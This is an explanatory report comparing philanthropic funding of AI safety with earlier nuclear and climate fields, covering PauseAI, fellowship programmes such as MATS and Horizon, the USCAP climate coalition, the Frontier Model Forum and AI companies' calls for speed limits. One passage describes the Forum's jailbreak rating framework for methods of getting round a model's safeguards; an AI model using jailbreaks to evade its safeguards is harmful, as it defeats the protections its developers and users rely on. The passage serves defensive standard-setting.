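Grassroots campaigners complain that almost none of this money reaches them. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, says it has received about $600,000 since it started in 2023. Coefficient Giving committed almost 600 times as much in 2025 alone. PauseAI has used its funding to build a presence in more than 15 countries, recruit thousands of supporters and volunteers, and hold a protest of 300 people in London, the largest on AI safety up to then.

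In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), an organiser of PauseAI US alleges that Open Philanthropy refused to consider a pause in 2023 because refusing served the interests of the AI company Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015 and 2019, before Anthropic existed, that it worried about premature or harmful regulation. Its caution therefore didn't begin as a way to benefit Anthropic, though it may have had other motives later.

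Funders have several reasons to prefer research and quiet policy work. A failed research project usually wastes only money, while a failed campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or leave a bad law in place for years. Tax law also makes it easier for a foundation to fund a report than a campaign to pass a bill. Funders worry about the tone of public protest too. According to Manifund, the company that organises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants says it does not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. But not every funder objects to strict controls. Tallinn's priorities for the fund include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

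The campaigners' best reply is that research takes too long if AI could transform society within a few years, which Coefficient Giving itself now thinks is a real possibility. Skocpol's criticism that the climate campaign had few organised supporters also helps their case, because legislatures rarely act on public worries until somebody organises the people who have them. In 2025, Pew Research Center surveys cited by the Mellon Foundation found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and that 55 per cent wanted more control over how it is used in their lives.

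The climate case also shows the risk of partisanship, which made laws harder to pass. It is unclear whether a mass movement on AI would prevent partisanship or speed it up. Coefficient Giving could afford to find out, since a grant of $5 million a year would be half of one per cent of its expected commitments for 2026. The grant would multiply PauseAI's average income about 25 times. The more serious question is whether a group whose biggest protest drew 300 people could use so much money.

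### Three differences from the older fields

AI safety is growing much faster than the nuclear and climate fields did. Ford could also act quickly, but it waited four years before offering Harvard an endowment, while Kairos doubled its staff in six months and planned to double again in the next six. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. But fast growth gives managers less time to learn from mistakes before they repeat them on a larger scale. Some funders are also struggling to keep up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round recommended more than twice the top of its original estimate, and the organisers admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays.

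AI safety researchers can also join the companies they study, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and continue much the same research. Nuclear physicists who joined a weapons laboratory usually had to give up the freedom to publish. The AI companies also pay far more than nonprofits, and Resolution says it can't match the shares they offer. Some people move the other way, and Coefficient Giving encourages company staff to leave and start their own projects. These moves make the effect of a grant hard to judge, because a researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a company might make its products safer, help it build more powerful ones, or both.

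Endowed university centres, which kept arms control studies alive after Ford lost interest, play only a small part in AI safety and governance. Berkeley's centre and CSET both grew on grants that run out after a few years. Universities still get project money, including $10 million for AI safety from Schmidt Sciences in 2025, but the largest new grants go to independent organisations that can hire faster and buy more computing power. Universities can also close their centres, as Oxford did in 2024 with the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the field's oldest research groups.

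Choosing spendable grants over endowments makes sense if powerful AI is close. An endowment that pays out 5 per cent a year would have released only about a quarter of its original value after five years, and the rest might come too late to matter. But if the technology takes twenty years, the field will repeatedly need new grants. At the same payout rate, endowing just the $108 million base of Resolution's grant would have provided about $5.4 million a year indefinitely, roughly twice what Berkeley's centre receives from its 2021 grant.

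## Do fellowships produce lasting policy experts?

Much of the new money for AI safety pays for training, as Ford's and MacArthur's grants for arms control often did. Funders in both fields hoped that people who spent a few months or years on the subject would stay in it. Many have, but the published figures rarely show how many would have worked in the field without the training.

### Fellows in the nuclear field

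Fellows at Harvard's arms control centre did their research at the university. The centre had 11 fellows in 1973–74 and, by Steven Miller's count, more than 400 over the next quarter-century, or about 16 a year. The Social Science Research Council's MacArthur-funded fellowships in peace and security went to doctoral students and recent PhDs at any university and required them to train in a second discipline. Since 1987 the Scoville fellowship has sent recent graduates to arms control and peace organisations in Washington for six to nine months. The Stanton Foundation pays doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors to work on nuclear security for about a year, at Harvard's centre and elsewhere.

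These fellows mostly worked outside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began placing scientists in government in 1973, the year of Ford's first large grants. The programme started with seven fellows in Congress, according to AAAS's *Who We Are*. The 2024–25 class had 281, most of them in federal agencies, and AAAS's *Program History* counts 4,645 alumni. Agencies pay for most of the fellows they host, and scientific societies sponsor many of those in Congress, so the programme has never depended on one foundation's interest in a subject. But it covers all of science, and only some of its fellows work on weapons. AAAS reports that 88 per cent of alumni gained lasting professional connections, but that figure doesn't show how many still work in policy.

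### Fellows in the AI field

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places experts on AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It had placed more than 80 by January 2026 and was training another 35, its largest cohort, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Under the 2027 terms given in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), junior fellows serve for six months and others for a year, and some can stay for a second term. Horizon pays the salary while the host directs the work, so a congressional committee gets an expert at no charge. The arrangement has drawn criticism because of who funds Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard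 Charitable in 2024, but both manage money for other donors, whose names don't appear in the filings.

TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. *Where They're Serving*, its list of the 2026 cohort, lists AI among the subjects of nine of the 15 fellows, and they work for members of both parties. TechCongress takes no corporate money and gets no more than 20 per cent of its budget from any one funder.

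The other large AI programmes train people outside government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in London, offers three-month research fellowships. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, mostly on technical safety. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers. Fellows receive a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

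BlueDot Impact takes people at the earliest stage. It runs courses and makes grants. Manifund reports that BlueDot had given 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, an average of about $7,200. The largest are career transition grants of up to $200,000 for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. In September 2026 BlueDot also took over Coefficient Giving's programme of grants for career changers.

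| Programme | Length | Recent size | Pay or grant | Later careers, mostly as the programmes report them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | Usually a year, renewable | 281 fellows (2024–25) | – | – |
| Horizon | 6 or 12 months, renewable | 35 fellows (2026) | Salary of $78,000, $130,000 or over $190,000, by seniority | Over 90% moved into full-time policy or government roles |
| TechCongress | About a year | 15 fellows (2026) | $96,720 a year for senior fellows | Over two-thirds stayed in the public sector |
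| GovAI | 3 months | – | – | About 80% in AI safety, an outsider's rough estimate for nine fellowships combined |
| MATS | 12 weeks | About 120 offers (summer 2026) | $15,000, plus $12,000 for computing | About 80% in AI safety or security |
| BlueDot | Varies | 1,276 grants | About $7,200 on average | 25% of course graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |

The pay figures are roughly comparable once one allows for length. MATS's stipend works out at $65,000 a year, half of what Horizon pays a mid-level fellow. (TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* is the source for its stipend, which requires eight years of work or graduate study.)

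The career figures can't be ranked because each programme counts something different. TechCongress's two-thirds figure includes any public-sector job. Only 30 of its first 123 fellows, or 24 per cent, became full-time congressional staff, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. Horizon counts "policy" roles, which could include jobs outside government. Founders Pledge's earlier assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service, but that it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role.

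The GovAI figure comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Clay used LinkedIn to look up 647 people from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI and 218 from MATS. Clay decided by eye whether each person still worked in AI safety and warns that the result is only a rough guide. People who mention an AI safety fellowship on their profile are also probably more likely to have stayed in the field than people who leave it out.

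### Who would have stayed anyway?

Suppose that 80 of a programme's 100 fellows still work in the field three years later, as do 60 of 100 finalists it rejected. The programme can truthfully advertise 80 per cent retention, but about 60 of the fellows would probably have stayed without the fellowship, so it can claim credit for at most 20 percentage points of that.

The true effect is likely to be smaller than 20 points, because the programme chose the applicants it thought most able and committed. If those qualities alone would have kept another eight fellows in the field, the effect is 12 points. Because of this selection bias, a programme that picks people who would have succeeded anyway will look successful even if it teaches them nothing.

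The difference greatly affects the cost of each additional expert. Horizon's 2027 terms give a mid-level fellow $130,000 in salary and $20,000 in stipends for benefits and professional development. If the fellowship raised the share of fellows who become lasting experts by 20 percentage points, one fellow in five would be an additional expert, at a cost of $750,000 each. With the same effect, MATS would spend $135,000 on stipends and computing for each additional researcher, before housing and staff. Nobody knows whether either programme's effect is near 20 points. Horizon's money also buys a year of useful work in a government office, whatever the fellow does next.

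Rejected finalists may join another fellowship. Clay found that 139 of the 647 alumni had done at least one other. If other fellowships kept many of the 60 finalists in the field, 20 points is still a fair limit on this programme's effect, but it understates the combined effect of fellowships.

Small cohorts also make comparisons imprecise. With 35 people in each group, the size of Horizon's 2026 cohort, a 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could explain all of it. With 120 in each group, about one MATS cohort, the margin is 11 points. Most programmes would have to combine several years of data, or pool their data with other programmes, to learn much.

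### A study that followed the finalists

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) makes this comparison for four other fellowships, all American programmes that bring people into government. The best known was the Presidential Management Fellows Program, a federal scheme for people with graduate degrees. The study used public professional profiles to trace the jobs of 2,141 fellows and finalists for up to ten years before they applied and nine years after. It then compared how the two groups' careers changed, which corrects for any stable difference between them, such as a longer record of public service.

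In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. This is good evidence that a fellowship can change a career. It is also evidence that raw retention figures exaggerate, because 57 per cent of the finalists worked in government at some point after the fellowship period. (The 57 per cent covers several years and the 30 points only one, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.)

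The result may not carry over to AI or nuclear policy. Some of the fellowships let an agency hire a fellow directly at the end, while ordinary applicants for federal jobs wait 98 days on average, so much of the effect could come from bypassing the ordinary hiring process. Some of the finalists had also failed to find a placement, which may mean that agencies wanted them less. The study also counts any job in federal, state or local government as a success, including when a fellow trained in arms control moves to housing policy, which a nuclear funder would consider a loss.

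The Trump administration has since ended the Presidential Management Fellows Program. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that closing it could make government look like an unreliable employer and deter applicants for years. Privately funded fellowships can keep paying fellows through such a change, but they can't make an agency hire them afterwards.

### Why AI programmes haven't made the comparison

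*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, Horizon and BlueDot, publish about their results. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants, though all of them reject most applicants and keep those applicants' scores and contact details. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

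Several programmes ask alumni what would have happened had they not taken part. At MATS, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure combines two very different answers, and alumni may also credit the programme out of gratitude. Thirty per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters points out that people this determined might well have entered the field on their own.

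Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. This is a reasonable aim if powerful AI is only a few years away, but the three-year check in my worked example would miss the benefit of people arriving sooner.

Ten per cent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months. A programme could also measure whether it speeds up careers by comparing how long fellows and rejected finalists took to find their first job in the field.

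Kidd also rejected the idea of choosing fellows by lottery, because the mentors are volunteers who want to pick the best people. Thomas-Walters had proposed the easier method of looking up past applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff. People within a few points of each other are probably about equally good, so any later difference between them is mostly due to the fellowship. There is some evidence that scores are this imprecise. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two who had done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

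Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, raised the strongest objection to studying borderline applicants. They said that in a cohort of 15, the top three often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and such a study would never measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible. A funder can use a borderline comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist. One exceptional participant may justify a whole cohort. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the research group Apollo Research, says the group would not exist without MATS.

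Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail, according to Kidd, but has not published the results, so other funders and applicants can't learn from them.

### Too few jobs for nuclear fellows

A fellowship produces a lasting expert only if somebody hires the fellow afterwards. Harvard's centre alone trained more than 400 people in 25 years, while MacArthur's programme of new professorships, begun in 2002, announced fewer than ten. Fellows could also go into government, and a few rose very high, including Ashton Carter of the Harvard centre, who became defence secretary. But government jobs depended on elections and on whether officials cared about arms control, and people who took them had to stop criticising the government in public.

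Think tanks and advocacy groups hired other fellows, mostly with foundation grants. The MacArthur Foundation reported in 2024 that when it left the field, most of the established organisations it had supported doubted they could carry on as before. Newcomers also found it hard to establish themselves. Funding more fellowships without also funding jobs would not have solved this, because most of the additional fellows would have left.

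### Too many AI fellows, or too few managers?

AI safety has far more money, but it may be heading for a similar problem at the junior level. Thomas-Walters cites a review of the field's talent shortages by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. The field had only about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Some fellows will do a second fellowship and others will return to a degree, but the field would still have to grow very fast to employ the rest.

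Żurek finds that the real shortages are of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, whom a 12-week programme can't produce. MATS heard a similar account from 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders it interviewed in late 2025. They said that employers were extremely selective, promising candidates could not get in, and AI tools were raising the standard for new staff. If employers already have several good candidates for each junior post, a fellow who gets one may displace someone equally good. The 20 points in the example would then overstate the benefit to the field, even if they were an exact measure of the effect on the fellows.

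Of the MATS fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024, 33 per cent were doing independent research by December, 22 per cent were pursuing a PhD, 6 per cent worked at technical safety organisations and 17 per cent had not found a job, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. All four people from that cohort who answered MATS's 2025 alumni survey worked in AI safety. The fellows who had been without jobs may have found work by then, but people without jobs are also less likely to answer a career survey.

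Funders now support people through this gap. BlueDot offers career grants, and Horizon gives up to $100,000 to people looking for work in AI policy. Such grants keep good researchers from leaving the field for lack of a few months' rent. But they don't create permanent jobs, and independent researchers who live on grants have to keep applying for new ones.

### The pull of the AI companies

A nuclear fellow who could not find a post usually had to change subject or join the government. AI safety fellows can also join an AI company, which makes the field less risky to enter and probably attracts people who would not have risked a career in arms control. But a programme can also keep its alumni in AI safety without adding to the number of independent experts. A researcher on Anthropic's safety team counts towards an 80 per cent retention figure, but can't criticise Anthropic as freely as a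 professor could.

It is hard to say how many fellows take this route. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 alumni, or 4.5 per cent, worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. The estimate left out alumni on the safety teams, and there may be many more of them. MATS's 2025 survey doesn't give a clear answer either. For one cohort, it puts 94 per cent of respondents at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap almost completely or contain mistakes.

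The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three fellows from the earlier cohorts who said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, though one of the two combined this with alignment research.

Placements in government offer some protection against this pull, since fellows build contacts and skills that are most useful in Washington. But a technologist who has spent a year writing AI policy for a Senate committee is also valuable to a company that wants to influence the committee. Nuclear funders had to create jobs so that independent experts could stay in the field, and AI funders also have to make such jobs attractive enough to compete with the companies. Horizon's new senior fellowships, at more than $190,000 a year, indicate the likely cost.

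## Can funders bring the regulated companies to their side?

AI companies compete with foundations for experts, but companies that face regulation can also be useful allies. Legislators usually hear from an industry through its trade associations, which tend to protect the members that would lose the most from regulation. A foundation can pay a nonprofit to recruit firms that are willing to be regulated. If a few big employers say they would accept a law, legislators see that the industry is divided, and a senator who is nervous about voting yes can point to those companies. In return, the companies expect a say in the terms.

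### A council for companies

In 1998 the Pew Charitable Trusts, whose fortune came from Sun Oil, provided $12 million to launch the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Pew warms to climate change*. The centre published reports, testified to Congress and formed a Business Environmental Leadership Council of 13 companies. In their founding statement, which the centre published, the companies asked for a response to climate change that was cost-effective, global and compatible with economic growth.

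About a decade later the council had 46 members, most of them among the largest American companies. A representative of the centre told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that every member had to accept the principle of mandatory climate legislation. Members did not have to agree on what the law should contain, so a company could join without knowing what it would pay. The centre also checked its policy recommendations with the companies, so it learned what would work in each industry and the companies could object early.

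The council still exists and has 42 members. The centre that runs it is now called the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES). The council has kept companies talking about climate policy for 28 years, though that doesn't show that it changed any votes.

### Writing the terms of a law

In January 2007 a group of large companies and four environmental organisations, including the Pew Center, formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to press for a national law. Two years later, when its members were 26 companies and five environmental organisations, it published a Blueprint for Legislative Action. USCAP's *Summary Overview* (2009) says that federal policymakers had asked for a detailed consensus.

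The companies' most valuable request was for free permits. Besides setting the cap, the government has to decide who gets the permits and at what price. Suppose a power company emits 50 million tonnes a year and a permit for one tonne costs $15. If the government auctions the permits, the company pays $750 million a year. If it gets them free and then cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes, it can sell the spare permits for $150 million. The cap on total emissions is the same either way, so free permits were an attractive way to win companies over, but the government gave up money it could have returned to households. USCAP estimated that all the permits would be worth trillions of dollars over the life of the programme.

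The table compares the Blueprint with the bill that the House passed in June 2009, as Breakthrough Institute's *Blast from the Past* describes it.

| Subject | USCAP Blueprint | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2020 | 80–86% of the 2005 level | 83% of the 2005 level |
| Offsets (paying for cuts outside the cap) | 2 billion tonnes a year, rising to 3 billion if a new board agreed | 2 billion tonnes a year |
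| Permits | "A significant portion" free at first, then phased out | Most given away free |
| New coal plants | Emissions standards for plants permitted from 2015, if Congress funded carbon capture | Conventional plants allowed if they could add carbon capture by 2025 |

The bill's target for 2020, a 17 per cent cut from 2005 levels, was exactly the midpoint of USCAP's range. The United States emitted about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2005, so the cut came to about 1.2 billion tonnes. The bill's offset rules were so generous that companies could in theory have met the whole target by paying for reductions outside the cap, including in other countries.

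USCAP clearly influenced the bill, but it probably wasn't the only reason for the free permits. The first draft left open who would get permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Waxman-Markey Draft Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009), and industry groups in general wanted them to be free at the start. The House might well have given many away without USCAP's Blueprint.

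Free permits especially benefited coal. Point Carbon (2009), a carbon market analysis firm, told Greenpeace that free permits would keep some old coal plants running longer than if their owners had to buy the permits. This can happen if owners lose a plant's permits when they close it, because the permits then reward them for keeping it open.

### Why three companies left

On 16 February 2010, BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar announced that they would not renew their USCAP membership. The oil companies objected mainly to how the bill divided its costs. Refiners would need permits for the fuel they sold, and ConocoPhillips complained that the House bill penalised American refineries and ignored natural gas. BP's spokesman said the concessions to coal would leave demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years, according to AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition*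 (2010).

Their complaints show a difficulty with using free permits to win support. The number of permits is fixed, so a permit given to a coal plant can't go to a refinery. In late 2009 oil companies in USCAP circulated a plan to replace the refiners' obligation with a fee on motorists, but the other members apparently never accepted it. ConocoPhillips (2010) still said it supported mandatory federal limits on emissions. Like the members of the Pew council, it could support a law in principle while opposing the only bill that had passed either chamber of Congress.

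Some members of the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) were also funding opposition to the cap-and-trade bill. BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell all belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against cap and trade in the summer of 2009, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). BP and ConocoPhillips later left USCAP but remained in the institute, while Shell stayed in both.

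ConocoPhillips benefited from joining USCAP. On the day it joined in April 2007, the investment firm Trillium withdrew a shareholder resolution that would have pressed the company to invest in low-carbon technology. In 2010, a Trillium vice president said ConocoPhillips had done "quite the opposite" of living up to its promises.

Other companies did break with their trade associations. In autumn 2009 three electricity companies in USCAP, PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon, left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate legislation. Nike resigned from the Chamber's board but remained a member. Nike belonged to a different coalition, which the nonprofit Ceres had started in 2008 with consumer brands such as Starbucks and Levi Strauss. These companies wanted the government to auction all the permits, a much tougher demand than USCAP's. The demand was easy for them to make because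 shoe and coffee companies would have had to buy few permits.

### Did USCAP help or hurt?

USCAP's defenders can point to the House vote, where the bill would have failed if four supporters had voted no. Many Democrats represented districts that depended on coal or heavy industry, and support from companies like Duke Energy, a large coal-burning utility, made it easier for them to vote yes. Without free permits, the bill would very likely have lost more than four of them.

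Critics think environmental groups gave too much away at the start. In ThinkProgress' *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan*, the climate blogger Joe Romm called the Blueprint "unilateral disarmament", because opponents would bargain it down further. Romm later decided that the resulting bill was better than he had expected, though still far too weak. Skocpol argues that campaigners bargained with companies when they should have been organising the public. A law that gives most of its permits to companies also offers voters fewer visible benefits, and so fewer reasons to defend it.

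Both sides are partly right. The concessions probably helped in the House, but they didn't help in the Senate, where no Republican would support the bill in the end. It is less clear that they reduced public support for the bill, because nobody knows whether voters would have rallied behind a version that sent them the auction money. The agreement also constrained environmental groups more than companies. A group that had signed the Blueprint would have found it awkward to campaign for something stronger, while a company that disliked the bill could just leave.

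### Industry bodies for AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and later brought in nonprofits and academics. The partnership publishes voluntary guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it saw no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes. BP had left USCAP when a law looked likely to become expensive, but companies had no such reason to leave the Partnership on AI because it asked so little of them.

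The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six board members work for these companies, and the Forum's revenue in 2025 was $3 million, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Members must be able to build advanced models, have a record of working on safety and intend to contribute to the Forum. Unlike the companies on the Pew council, they don't have to support legislation.

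In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, set up the AI Safety Fund, which raised about $12 million. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second gave more than $5.2 million to 11, chosen from over 100 proposals. One grant helped pay for a 322-question test of whether AI models can help people solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics can use the test, as well as the companies.

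The rounds left less than $3 million, before administrative costs. The fund announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026, and Manifund thinks it is winding down. The Meridian Institute, which originally managed the fund, said in 2025 that the institute was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The change may have slowed the fund, but it was always small for companies of this size. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood Research is almost six times as large. The companies can pay for safety research themselves, so they need little help from a foundation, and the fund gave them no reason to accept a law.

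The Frontier Model Forum may be more useful for agreeing technical standards. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and attempts to attack them. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* offers a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards. It scores how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026, though companies don't have to follow the resulting framework.

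### When the companies ask for limits

Leaders of AI companies have called for regulation since at least 2023, apparently without any foundation recruiting them. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had so far focused on measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports because little else had seemed possible (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026). A month later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

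The requests then became stronger. In September Pachocki called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). That month *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking an understanding with China. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include audits and "speed limits" on AI systems that build their own successors.

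On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. But their post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026). The USCAP companies had agreed to numerical targets for four years before Congress wrote its bill, but three left when they saw how the bill would divide the costs. The AI companies' support has not yet faced a similar test.

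Even the unit of measurement is in dispute. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay below a limit based on this measure and still make its models much more capable. Cap and trade had problems with offsets, but its unit, a tonne of carbon dioxide, was not in dispute.

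### Few companies and private knowledge

An agreement should be easier to reach in AI because fewer companies are involved. USCAP needed a consensus among 26 companies from industries with conflicting interests, while a deal among half a dozen AI developers would cover much of the frontier development in the United States. But a private agreement among a few competitors to slow down can look like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Such an agreement would also leave out Chinese developers.

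The terms could favour the companies that proposed them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out. This objection is fair against the audits, which would cost Anthropic little extra and its rivals more. It is less convincing against a limit on capabilities, which would bind the leading company first and give others time to catch up.

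Rivalry between the companies can help outsiders spot self-serving terms. Oil companies publicly complained about coal's gains in the House bill, and Kaplan published his objections to OpenAI's measure within about two weeks of Pachocki proposing it. Outsiders can't rely on this, though, because companies have no reason to expose a term that benefits all of them.

AI companies also hold much of the evidence. Point Carbon could work out from the bill what coal stood to gain, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, needed Anthropic's internal data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives its main conclusions and discloses the redactions,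 but readers can't check much of the reasoning. The problem is hard to avoid, since publishing the details could speed up the AI race.

Amodei proposes giving evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Karpf doubts that this would work without a government behind it. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators paid by the company's backers won't be independent. Foundations could solve part of this by matching company salaries. Karpf cites advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year. Paying 25 evaluators that much would cost $10 million, about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But a grant can't stop a company from withdrawing access, so the evaluators would also need legal powers.

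AI funders therefore have less need to recruit companies than climate funders did, and more need for independent experts who can tell whether a company's proposal would work. They can also look at what else a company's leaders fund. Brockman, who co-signed OpenAI's call for limits, was the biggest donor to a political committee that promotes industry-friendly AI policy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

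## What happens when industry money organises against regulation?

Companies that expect to lose from a law can also pay to stop it. American oil, coal and car companies worked against limits on emissions for about two decades before the cap-and-trade bill reached the Senate. They and their allies used some of the same methods as the foundations that supported limits, including core support, think tanks and regranting.

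### The climate counter-network

In 1989 a group of companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. Its members included Exxon, Shell, BP, Ford and the American Petroleum Institute. The coalition lobbied at international climate talks and told politicians and reporters that the science was too uncertain to justify expensive measures. But in a 1995 document that The New York Times made public in 2009, its own scientific advisers wrote that the basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". They had also drafted a rebuttal of the leading sceptics, but the coalition's managers told them to leave it out.

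The coalition ran on a small budget. It had $1.68 million in 1997, when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, though an allied advertising campaign reportedly cost another $13 million. BP left around that time, and Shell and Ford followed within two years. The coalition closed in 2002, after President George W. Bush rejected the protocol.

Conservative think tanks proved more durable. The Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and others published reports, testified to Congress and supplied commentators to the press. ExxonMobil funded some of these groups, and family foundations such as Scaife, Bradley and Koch gave much more. Scaife money had also helped build the conservative legal movement. These donors already supported institutions with the staff and contacts to take up the subject whenever a climate bill appeared, so they did not have to create a field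 to fight climate laws.

Over time the donors became harder to identify. In a donor-advised fund, a donor pays money into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction and later recommends who should receive the money. The charity reports its grants but does not have to link them to individual donors. DonorsTrust and its sister organisation, Donors Capital Fund, offer such accounts to conservative and libertarian donors. Donor-advised funds also obscure the sources of some of the money behind the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Horizon fellowships.

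### What $900 million a year paid for

The sociologist Robert Brulle tried to measure this network in *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014). He listed 118 organisations that opposed action on climate change and found usable tax filings for 91, covering 2003 to 2010. He then matched the groups with records of foundation grants. The 91 groups' combined income averaged just over $900 million a year.

The study's figure was the groups' whole income, and most of them worked on many subjects. The Heritage Foundation, for example, also worked on tax, defence and welfare policy. The Guardian reported the study under a headline saying that conservative groups spent up to $1 billion a year fighting action on climate change. That total wrongly included money the groups spent on other subjects.

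Brulle traced $558 million in grants from 140 foundations over the eight years, about 8 per cent of the groups' total income. The rest came from sources the groups did not have to itemise in public, such as individual gifts, company contributions and membership dues. DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund's share of the traceable grants rose from about 3 per cent in 2003 to more than 20 per cent by 2010, while visible grants from ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations fell. The timing fits donors moving to a more private channel, but the records can't show whether these donors did so.

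### Who had more money in 2009?

Nisbet's *Climate Shift* (2011) compared the two sides' budgets for 2009, the year the House passed a cap-and-trade bill.

| | Environmental groups | Conservative groups and trade associations |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $1.7 billion | $907 million |
| Spending on programmes | $1.4 billion | $787 million |
| Estimated spending on climate and energy | $394 million | $259 million |

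By this count, environmental groups spent about 50 per cent more on climate and energy than their opponents. Many of the environmental groups disliked the finding, and critics attacked the method. The bottom row of the table depends on Nisbet's judgement of how much of each group's work concerned climate. It also leaves out what companies spent directly on lobbying and advertising, where an oil company would probably spend most.

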